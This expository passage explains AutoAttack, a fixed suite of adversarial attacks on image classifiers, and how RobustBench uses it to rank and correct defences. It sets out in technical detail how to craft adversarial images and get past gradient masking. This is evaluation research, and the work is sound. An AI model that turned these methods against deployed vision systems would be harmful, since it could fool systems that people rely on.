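Tramèr and his colleagues broke thirteen defences by studying each one closely. In the same year, Croce and Hein, at the University of Tübingen, wanted a test that would catch most inflated robustness claims without such study. They wanted anyone to be able to run it on any classifier without tuning.

AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks. Two are new versions of PGD. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an input that fools the classifier, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Six years later, AutoAttack is still the usual test for image defences, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool that RobustBench uses.

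### Three habits that inflated scores

Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could report robustness figures that were far too high. They blamed three habits: running PGD with a fixed step size, having it maximize the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for classifiers), and using few attacks other than PGD and weaker relatives such as the fast gradient sign method.

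PGD uses a fixed step size, and nobody knows in advance which one will work best against a given defence. On a classifier by Mustafa and colleagues (2019), PGD left an accuracy of 17.0 per cent with a step of a tenth of the radius, and 4.4 per cent with a step of twice the radius. On one version of Ensemble Diversity, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, the same change raised accuracy from 7.3 to 17.2 per cent. An evaluator who used either step size on both defences would have overestimated the robustness of one of them.

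Running PGD for more steps does not fix this. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes. The loss mostly levelled off after a few steps, at a lower value than their method reached. A run stuck like this still passes the guidelines' check of doubling the number of steps.

### Auto-PGD

The first remedy is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps to explore the whole ball and shortens them only when progress stalls. The smaller steps refine the best image found so far.

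Each update has two parts. The attack first takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional image $z$, then mixes that step with the previous one:

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla f(x^{(k)})\right)\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $\eta^{(k)}$ is the current step size, $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection back into the allowed region, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The last term is called momentum. Suppose a colour value has just moved from 96 to 100 and the step size is 4. If the gradient still points upwards, the value moves by 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 4 and reaches 104. If the gradient has reversed, the value moves by −0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = −2 and reaches 98, whereas plain PGD would return it to 96. Momentum therefore reduces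 the zigzagging that large steps cause.

The first step size is $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball. With a radius of $\epsilon = 8$, a provisional step of 16 takes a colour value from anywhere in its allowed range to one end of it.

At certain checkpoints Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
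2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles. A search could repeat a pattern of three steps that raise the loss and one that lowers it indefinitely, which would satisfy the 75 per cent rule without ever beating its earlier best. Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far, because smaller steps make the search more local and the best known image is a sensible place to search around.

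The positions of the checkpoints depend on the total number of steps $N$. Checkpoint $j$ falls at step $\lceil (d_1 + \dots + d_j)\, N \rceil$, where $d_j$ is the share of the budget that interval $j$ takes up. The first interval has $d_1 = 0.22$, and for the later ones

$$d_j = \max(d_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

Each interval is 3 per cent of the budget shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 per cent. The table below shows the schedule for 100 steps. Its last row assumes a radius of 8 and a search that stalls every time.

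| Checkpoint at step | 0 | 22 | 41 | 57 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since the last one | – | 22 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Step size from here on | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

At step 22, the attack keeps its step size only if at least 17 of those 22 steps raised the loss. With a budget of 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint would come at step 220, so exploration lasts longer. Croce and Hein found that with a larger budget, the loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

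Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers. All versions had 100 steps and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. It left an average accuracy of 54.00 per cent, only slightly lower than the 54.84 per cent left by the most reliable fixed version. Where Auto-PGD lost, the winner was usually PGD with a very large step of $2\epsilon$, which works badly on most other models. Croce and Hein think those defences had made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods, so PGD with such large steps did better by behaving like a partly guided random search.

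### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The choice of loss made more difference. The cross-entropy loss for an image with correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

with $z_i$ for the logits. When the classifier is nearly certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the sum shrinks. This is the fault that had protected defensive distillation, and any defence that makes the logits very large can have it too.

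The loss from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, avoids the softmax but still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. They proposed dividing by another difference of logits, so that the scale cancels. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

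where $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third largest. Take a classifier with logits 5, 3 and 1, the first of them for the correct class. The loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. With logits of 50, 30 and 10 it is −20/40, which is again −0.5, and the gradient with respect to the image also stays the same.

| Logits | Probabilities of the two wrong classes | Cross-entropy gradient, relative to the first row | DLR loss |
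|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.12 and 0.016 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 2 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ and 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0 after rounding | −0.5 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the tiny values in the second row would not weaken the attack in exact arithmetic. The attack fails when rounding turns them into zeros, as in the third row.

The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. For example, if the correct class has a logit of 3 and the other two classes have logits of 4 and 1, the loss is +1/3. While the classifier is still right, an attack can raise the loss by closing the gap between the correct class's logit and the second-highest logit.

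A classifier by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) gives the clearest case of a bad loss defeating every step size. It was 81.30 per cent accurate on ordinary images. With the cross-entropy loss, all six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD itself left exactly the same accuracy, 78.94 per cent, because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left about 44 per cent. (The published figure was 43.17, so Atzmon and colleagues had not been misled by this fault themselves.)

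Across the 43 classifiers, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD from 54.00 to 48.53 per cent, several times the drop from the new step rule. Carlini and Wagner's loss came close to DLR on average, at 49.46 per cent, but on single models it was up to 21 points weaker and never more than 5 points stronger.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class $t$:

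$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because, when the target is the third-ranked class, the old one would differ from the numerator only in sign. The loss would then stay at −1 whatever the attack did to the image.

### FAB: looking for the nearest error

PGD searches for an adversarial example within a permitted radius of the input. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) instead searches for the closest adversarial example, and an evaluator then checks whether it lies within that radius. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, based FAB on the idea that the boundary between two classes is roughly flat up close.

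For the correct class $c$ and another class $l$, the distance from an image to this flattened boundary, in the l-infinity norm, is

$$d = \frac{|z_l - z_c|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_c \rVert_1}$$

The denominator sums how strongly each colour value affects the gap between the two logits. If the gap is 2 and the effects add up to 100, moving every colour value by 0.02 in the right direction should close the gap, and 0.02 is within the usual radius of 0.031. Multiplying the logits by ten gives 20 divided by 1,000, which is the same distance, so FAB is scale-invariant, like the DLR loss. FAB also needs no step size, since the distance to the boundary determines how far to move.

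One round of the attack goes as follows.

1. Compute the flattened boundary at the current image.
2. Find the nearest point on it to the current image, and the nearest point on it to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, slightly overshooting the boundary. The second point gets a small weight, at most 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which keeps the search from drifting away from the original.
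4. If the classifier now makes an error, record the image if it is the closest so far, then go back a tenth of the way towards the original and continue.

The attack follows the boundary while moving closer to the original image. It ends with a short search along the line between the original image and the best adversarial example found. One run gives the robust accuracy at every radius, because the attack finds the distance at which each image is misclassified.

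In tests on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five radii each, FAB gave the lowest l-infinity accuracy in 17 of the 30 cases, and PGD with the same number of restarts did so in 12. Average accuracy was 45.5 per cent under FAB and 46.1 per cent under PGD. The gap was much wider in the l2 norm, at 35.6 per cent under FAB and 44.9 per cent under PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly better in both norms. The two attacks therefore fail in different cases, and neither is always stronger.

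The standard version computes gradients for every class, which takes too much computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class at a time.

### Square Attack: random changes, kept if they help

Square Attack uses only the classifier's scores, so gradient masking does not affect it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) based it on random search, a method from the 1960s that tries random changes and keeps those that improve the result.

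The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly moves every colour channel up or down by the full radius. It then repeats four steps until the classifier makes an error or the queries run out.

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. For each of the three colour channels, choose up or down at random, and move that channel to the corresponding limit throughout the square.
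3. Send the new image to the classifier and compute the correct class's score minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the new image if this number fell, and otherwise discard it.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as the steps do in Auto-PGD. With AutoAttack's settings, they start at 29 pixels across on a CIFAR-10 image, nearly its full width, and end at 4.

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional filters, which process small square patches. A square change completely covers more of these patches than any other shape of the same area. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 patches, while a 3 by 12 strip contains 10. Consistent with this, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries on an ordinary ImageNet network, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. Starting from stripes instead of random noise cut the median from 26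 queries to 11.

Square Attack can do far better than PGD against networks that mask their gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity changes. They used l2 changes of up to 2.5, a setting in which the network was known to mask its gradients. PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0 per cent, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4 per cent.

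### The four attacks together

Croce and Hein fixed every setting once and used the same values for all models and image collections.

| Attack | Aim | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | any wrong class | 1 | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | one chosen wrong class per run | 9 | 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | one chosen wrong class per run | 9 | 100 steps |
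| Square Attack | any wrong class | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so all of them are targeted, while on ImageNet the targets are 9 out of 999. The target only guides the search, and any misclassification counts as a success. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD beat the untargeted form with five restarts on 35 of 36 models, in one case by more than 12 points. On MNIST the untargeted form was mostly better, but Square Attack beat both.

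Croce and Hein call the suite parameter-free, meaning that the user sets no parameters and so cannot choose values badly or in a way that favours the defence. The suite's many parameters, such as the 0.75 and the 0.22 in Auto-PGD, are fixed in advance.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, an image-by-image count that Athalye and colleagues had recommended. The suite's advantage over its best single attack varies a lot between networks. On a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained with additional unlabelled images, targeted Auto-PGD alone left 59.54 per cent of test images correctly classified and the whole suite left 59.53 per cent, a difference of one image in 10,000. On a network by Wang and Zhang (2019), the best single attack left 31.19 per cent and the suite left 29.35 per cent, so the attacks broke partly different images.

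The settings above add up to about 9,700 forward and backward passes through the network for an image that resists every attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted up to 7,566 in their own experiments, and they object that users cannot choose a rougher estimate that takes less computation or a better one that takes more.

Some researchers shorten the suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and leaves out FAB on the grounds that it was much weaker than the other attacks on the models in question. According to the paper, some borderline images then survive. Its scores can be used to compare its own models with each other, but not with models scored on the full suite.

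### A version for defences that act at random

A randomised classifier may classify the same image differently each time, so Croce and Hein changed the suite for such defences. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step (EOT) and runs once, untargeted, with each loss. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 queries, and it stops after 1,000 rounds to save time. They dropped FAB for most of these defences because it returns images that lie almost on the decision boundary, where a little randomness is enough to undo the error.

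The scoring also changes. For each test image, the evaluator takes the adversarial example that fooled the classifier most often in five trials, and reports the average accuracy over those trials.

They made nine such evaluations, on classifiers from three papers. Every result was lower than the published figure, seven of them by more than 10 points. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, fell from 52.8 to 26.3 per cent, though on only 1,000 images because it is slow to run. A classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) fell from 47.6 to 9.9 per cent. Cross-entropy, which had done badly on some deterministic models, was the better loss here. Raising it keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the right answer after the first error, which helps against a random defence because a narrow error isn't enough.

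### The results on 49 deterministic models

The main evaluation covered 49 deterministic classifiers, 43 trained to resist l-infinity changes and 6 trained to resist l2 changes. They came from recent papers, most of them published at leading conferences. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published figure for all but one classifier. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8.

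The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues (2019), which had a robust accuracy of 52.84 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with the published 52.81 per cent. Qin and colleagues had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which requires far more computation than AutoAttack.

The published figures for the other 35 models were too high by less than 10 points, often by only 2 to 5. Most of these models used variants of adversarial training. The figure for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, fell from 47.04 to 44.04 per cent. Their method had again held up, and several newer defences presented as improvements on it were clearly less robust.

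One of these was a network that Zhang and Wang (2019) trained using feature scattering, with a published accuracy of 60.6 per cent. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts left accuracy at 62.03 per cent, so a better step rule alone would have seemed to confirm the published figure. Carlini and Wagner's loss lowered accuracy to about 52 per cent, the DLR loss to 48.96, and targeted DLR to 37.29. The full suite lowered it to 36.64 per cent, about 7 points below the accuracy of the older network by Mądry and colleagues.

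The study's totals have some limits. Croce and Hein could only test models that other researchers shared or that they could retrain from public code, and several researchers did not answer or had nothing to share. Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test images, so small differences may partly be chance. Every defence in the study also predated AutoAttack. The results show that the suite was much better than the tests people had been using, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on defences that someone develops by running AutoAttack on one idea after another until the score goes up.

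### Why one strong attack was not enough

Targeted Auto-PGD was the best single attack. It improved on 45 of the 49 published figures, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 17 for Square Attack. It was also the most dependable, and was never more than 12 points behind the best of the other three attacks on any model. The largest shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack, and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

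The 89 points come from a defence by Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. It is one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, under the name Rethinking Cross Entropy. Ordinary training rewards a network for widening the gaps between its logits without limit, and Pang and his co-authors argued that this scatters each class's images thinly across the network's internal feature space. They instead fixed a centre for each class in advance and trained the network to place every image close to its class's centre, reasoning that dense clusters would make the network more robust. They tested the defence with several kinds of attack, including adaptive ones, and reported a significant improvement.

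Chan and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network by regularising its gradients. It was 93.52 per cent accurate on ordinary images, and its published accuracy under attack was 31.4 per cent. Its results under AutoAttack follow, alongside those of three other models.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
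| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

An evaluator using only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have reported 89.48 per cent for the first model, by far the best result at the time. The true figure is zero or very near it. Adding Square Attack would have lowered the estimate to about 36 per cent or a little less, close enough to the published 31.4 per cent to seem to confirm it.

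Croce and Hein had already traced the cause in their paper on FAB. PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2 per cent with either of two step sizes. When they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9 per cent with the smaller step and 2.5 per cent with the larger. The loss therefore caused most of the failure, and the step size caused the rest. FAB left 0.3 per cent on the original network with no adjustment.

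Pang and colleagues had noticed that cross-entropy was the wrong loss for attacking their network, so they ran PGD on their own training loss instead. This adaptive attack produced the 31.4 per cent figure. It was stronger than the standard attack but still missed adversarial examples for nearly a third of the test images. AutoAttack, a fixed suite written without any knowledge of the defence, did better than the attack they had adapted to it.

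They had also combined the method with adversarial training and reported 55.0 per cent robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 43.48 per cent, about the same as for Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained without the new loss. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in size.

The other rows show why Croce and Hein kept all four attacks. FAB and Square Attack failed badly on the second model, where cross-entropy worked well. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on the MNIST network, and on eight of the nine MNIST models overall. Two attacks broke the ninth completely. Square Attack was also the strongest on k-Winners Take All, whose jagged loss surface hampers any method that follows gradients.

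### How close the suite comes to the truth

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence. They did not present it as the ultimate attack, so adaptive attacks can still follow.

Users can't tell from AutoAttack's output when further testing is necessary. Scionis and colleagues object that a high score may mean either a strong defence or a weak attack, and the output doesn't show which. They suggest comparing AutoAttack with a larger pool of attacks, which a search program can also combine into new ensembles. This comparison still covers only attacks that have already been invented.

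One model in the 2020 study allowed a better check. Zhang and colleagues (2020) had trained an MNIST network so that most of its answers could be certified, and had proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32 per cent. Its measured accuracy was 96.38 per cent under the ordinary attack used for the published result and 93.96 per cent under AutoAttack. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points, and AutoAttack removed at least 79 per cent of the published result's overestimate. This check was not possible for the CIFAR-10 networks at the usual radius, because networks with strong certificates were still much less robust there than the best adversarially trained ones.

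## 2020 to 2026: how RobustBench ranks defences and corrects its scores

AutoAttack gave researchers a common test, which made it possible to rank defences. Francesco Croce already kept an online table of AutoAttack results, and later in 2020 he and his colleagues extended it into RobustBench. They counted more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness but thought it was still unclear which of the proposed methods worked.

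Errors in AutoAttack matter more in a ranking than in a single paper. If it overestimates a model's robustness by three points, the model may rank above several that are more robust, and other researchers may build on the wrong idea. Researchers who want first place also have a reason to keep changing a defence until AutoAttack fails on it, which Croce and colleagues call overadaptation. They try to limit the damage by restricting which models may enter and correcting scores when someone finds a better attack.

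### RobustML and other earlier rankings

An earlier website, RobustML, collected researchers' claims about their defences, along with attacks that other people had run against them. Unlike RobustBench, it required no standard attack, so a claim went unchecked until a volunteer studied the defence and attacked it. Croce and colleagues called the site a valuable contribution, but volunteers submitted evaluations too rarely to give a full picture of recent work.

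Other attempts had different faults. Two competitions at the NeurIPS conference, in 2017 and 2018, could only find the best defences that existed by their deadlines. DEEPSEC, a platform that tested many attacks on many defences, reported average accuracy across the attacks. A model that keeps 90 per cent accuracy under nine weak attacks and 0 per cent under a tenth would average 81 per cent, although its robust accuracy is zero.

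RobustBench runs a standard attack on every entry and adds volunteers' attacks where they exist. Its designers have become more cautious about relying on the standard attack. In 2020 they argued on their website that robustness can be estimated accurately "without adaptive attacks" if the ranking restricts which models it accepts. By May 2026 they had changed the wording to "mostly without adaptive attacks".

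### Three entry rules

RobustBench accepts a classifier only if it meets three conditions.

1. Its gradients with respect to the image are in general not zero.
2. It involves no randomness, so the same image always gets the same output.
3. It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying an image.

The first rule excludes classifiers that round their inputs, as thermometer encoding does, because rounding makes the gradients zero. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients. An evaluator could use only attacks that work without them, but Croce and colleagues consider these weaker. Another option is BPDA, but it is hard to standardise because each defence needs its own substitute for the rounding step. They also knew of no defence with competitive robustness that relied only on zero gradients.

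The second rule excludes randomized classifiers, partly because randomness makes the gradients used in attacks noisy. Averaging over many random draws often helps, but Tramèr and colleagues had shown that it isn't always enough. Scores are also harder to interpret. If a classifier labels an altered image correctly on seven runs out of ten, it is unclear whether the image counts as a failure, so a table that mixed random and deterministic classifiers would compare different quantities.

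The third rule would exclude Defense-GAN, which searches for a generated image that matches the input before classifying it. To get gradients, an attacker has to backpropagate through the whole search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Evaluators usually have to write loss functions by hand for such a defence.

Croce and colleagues justify all three rules by citing the 2019 guidelines. Defences that break the rules and have no certificate often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

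The rules exclude methods that use randomness well, however robust they are, so the top entry is only the best of the permitted kind. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the ranking, and that randomness can be useful, since some certificates depend on it. But they argue that reliable scores matter more than openness to every defence, because an open table might drastically overestimate some defences' robustness. They also promise to lift the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models. All three rules were still in force in May 2026.

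The reply is reasonable, since a ranking needs comparable scores, but it leaves the excluded defences without a common test. A bigger problem for the ranking is that a defence can follow all three rules and still mask its gradients. k-Winners Take All does both, because its gradients are misleading but not zero.

### Two columns for robust accuracy

To enter a model, researchers must have a public paper and send the trained network to the maintainers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model they haven't received if its designers ran AutoAttack, but they mark the score as unverified and may remove the entry later. These checks can catch defenders' mistakes and selective reporting, but not errors in AutoAttack's own results.

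To correct its scores, RobustBench includes a second column in its table, the best known robust accuracy, which gives the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation the maintainers have accepted. Anyone who finds a stronger attack can submit the result through a form on the project's code page. RobustBench ranks models by this second column, so a model can fall in the ranking years after publication.

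RobustBench's column for best known robust accuracy differs from its AutoAttack column only when another attack has beaten AutoAttack. The two figures match whether experts spent a month trying to break a model and failed or nobody tried. In the CIFAR-10 table of 2 April 2026, they are equal for 83 of the 99 entries, and readers cannot tell from the table how many of those 83 have been tested with any attack besides AutoAttack.

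Corrections can also get lost. The 2020 page listed the network by Qin and colleagues at 52.81 per cent, a figure taken from the original paper. This was the one model whose published figure AutoAttack did not lower in 2020. By 2026 both columns gave AutoAttack's figure, 52.84. The lower figure should have stayed, although the difference is only three test images.

Croce and colleagues also promised to replace AutoAttack if a new attack consistently outperforms it on a wide set of models, needs no tuning and takes a similar amount of computation. A stronger but much slower attack would therefore not become the standard, though its results could enter the second column. AutoAttack was still the standard in April 2026.

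### The warning flag and k-Winners Take All

Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning because of one model, which used the k-Winners Take All defence. Xiao and colleagues (2020) proposed the defence and reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent for it, but Tramèr and colleagues later broke it. The network in RobustBench labels 79.28 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
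|---|---|
| Published by Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack, with one run of Square Attack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 restarts | 7.40% |

AutoAttack runs its white-box attacks first, then runs Square Attack on the images they failed to break. On most networks, Square Attack breaks almost no additional images. Here it lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points, which suggested that the other three attacks were relying on misleading gradients.

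Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, since one run can get stuck where another would succeed. The number of unbroken images fell from 1,850 to 740 out of 10,000. This was the simplest kind of adaptive attack, since the evaluators changed only one setting after seeing how the model behaved.

AutoAttack had already removed about three-quarters of the known overestimate, but its score was still two and a half times the corrected score of 7.40 per cent. Even that may be too high, because an adaptive attack cited in a note in the table reduced accuracy to 0.16 per cent on a different network with the same defence.

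AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack, run after the white-box attacks, lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points (20 images out of 10,000). RobustBench marks the entry as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers ask for adaptive attacks on it. This partly addresses the complaint by Scionis and colleagues that users can't tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

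By April 2026 only two of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries had the flag. The second is a model by Kang and colleagues (2021), who added a block to an adversarially trained network that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28 per cent, compared with 66.58 for the original network. Adding adversarial images that Auto-PGD had computed on the original network lowered the model's accuracy to 64.20 per cent, below that of the original network. Another 32 entries, mostly older ones, are marked "Unknown" in the flag column.

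The flag depends on Square Attack finding images that the gradient attacks missed. But on most networks, including the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack is much weaker than the gradient attacks. If a defence causes the gradient attacks to miss a few hundred adversarial examples, Square Attack will probably miss most of them too, and the flag won't appear.

### MeanSparse

This seems to have happened with *MeanSparse* (2024), which proposes a way to make a network more robust after training. The method adds a step at the network's activation functions, where each layer transforms its values before passing them on, to remove small variations around the mean. For example, if a value has a mean of 2.0 and the step removes differences of up to 0.5, then 2.3 and 1.8 both become 2.0, while 3.1 stays the same. According to the paper, these small variations matter little for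 classifying ordinary images, but removing them greatly weakens an attacker's changes.

The paper reported new AutoAttack records on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 page of 3 April 2026 lists an AutoAttack score of 42.67 per cent for the original network and 44.78 per cent for the modified one. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes, going from 75.22 to 75.13 per cent.

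The new step is flat wherever it replaces a value with the mean, so its gradient is zero there. Elsewhere the gradient passes through normally, so the network as a whole still has non-zero gradients, as the first entry rule requires, but an attacker gets no information about the replaced values.

BPDA was designed for this kind of obstacle, and combining it with Auto-PGD lowered the modified network's accuracy from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent, breaking 253 more images out of 10,000. MALT, a 2024 attack by Melamed and colleagues, had lowered the original network's accuracy by one image, to 42.66 per cent. The original network now ranks first in the table and the modified version second.

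The same reversal happened with the other networks for which *MeanSparse* claimed records, and with a second CIFAR-10 network.

| Network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

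BPDA also produced the lower CIFAR-10 figures. The ImageNet correction comes from a table that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, but they don't name the attack in the table.

The improvement that AutoAttack measured has disappeared in every case. This is not enough to conclude that the added step makes networks less robust, because only the modified networks faced an attack designed for them, and three of the four differences are below 0.7 points.

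The MeanSparse entries on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pages have no warning flag, so Square Attack must have lowered each score by at most 0.2 points. Yet the suite had missed adversarial examples for 2 to 3 per cent of the test images.

### Small corrections to adversarially trained models

Most corrections are far smaller. In the CIFAR-10 table, 16 of the 99 entries have a best known figure below AutoAttack's.

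| Kind of entry | Number | Correction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 11 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| MixedNUTS, which combines two networks | 1 | 0.37 |
| Adversarially trained network with MeanSparse | 2 | 2.18 and 3.14 |
| Adversarially trained network with the block by Kang and colleagues | 1 | 7.08 |
| k-Winners Take All | 1 | 11.10 |

The eleven adversarially trained networks come from three papers from 2020 and 2021 by Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues, who tested them with AutoAttack and another attack, MultiTargeted. The score of the highest-ranked of the eleven, from March 2021, fell from 66.58 to 66.56 per cent, a difference of two images out of 10,000. Five years later, no one had submitted a lower score for it.

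AutoAttack therefore appears to be very accurate on ordinary adversarially trained networks and less accurate on networks with an unusual component. One reason for caution is that MultiTargeted may miss the same adversarial examples as AutoAttack, because it is a form of PGD that aims at one wrong class after another, much like AutoAttack's targeted attack.

Other evidence points the same way, however. MALT lowered the scores of two adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks by 0.01 and 0.06 points. Mądry and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard of attacks on their own CIFAR-10 network, where many researchers have tested new methods. In 2021 the best attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the second, which was 0.04 ahead of the third. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may be overfitted to that network, so an attack that succeeds on it may not work well on others. But such close results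 after so many attempts suggest that better attacks would lower this network's score only slightly.

A certificate for one small network in the table also proves that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24 per cent. AutoAttack's estimate is 32.64 per cent, which is therefore at most 0.4 points too high. The network classifies only 44.73 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and its result is little evidence of how accurate AutoAttack's estimates are for the large networks at the top of the table.

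Large corrections are rare in the table overall but common near the top. If the table were sorted by AutoAttack's score alone, the first five entries would be these.

| AutoAttack score | Model | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| 75.28% | First network with MeanSparse | 73.10% |
| 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues, larger network | 73.71% |
| 72.08% | Second network with MeanSparse | 68.94% |
| 71.59% | Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 71.59% |
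| 71.28% | Kang and colleagues | 64.20% |

Three of these five scores were too high by more than 2 points, compared with one of the other 94. Attackers probably pay more attention to leading models, which would explain part of the difference. Sorting by score explains another part, because it brings both robust models and models that cause AutoAttack to fail to the top. Someone who uses AutoAttack to pick the best defence is therefore more exposed to its errors than someone who uses it to test a model chosen for other reasons.

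### The tables in 2026

In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) ranked first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy and 93.68 per cent accuracy on ordinary images. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and 300 million synthetic images. The network by Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04 per cent robust accuracy. The best robust accuracy in 2020 was 65.87 per cent. Croce and colleagues observed in 2021 that the leading entries were still variants of adversarial training, and the 2026 leader is one too.

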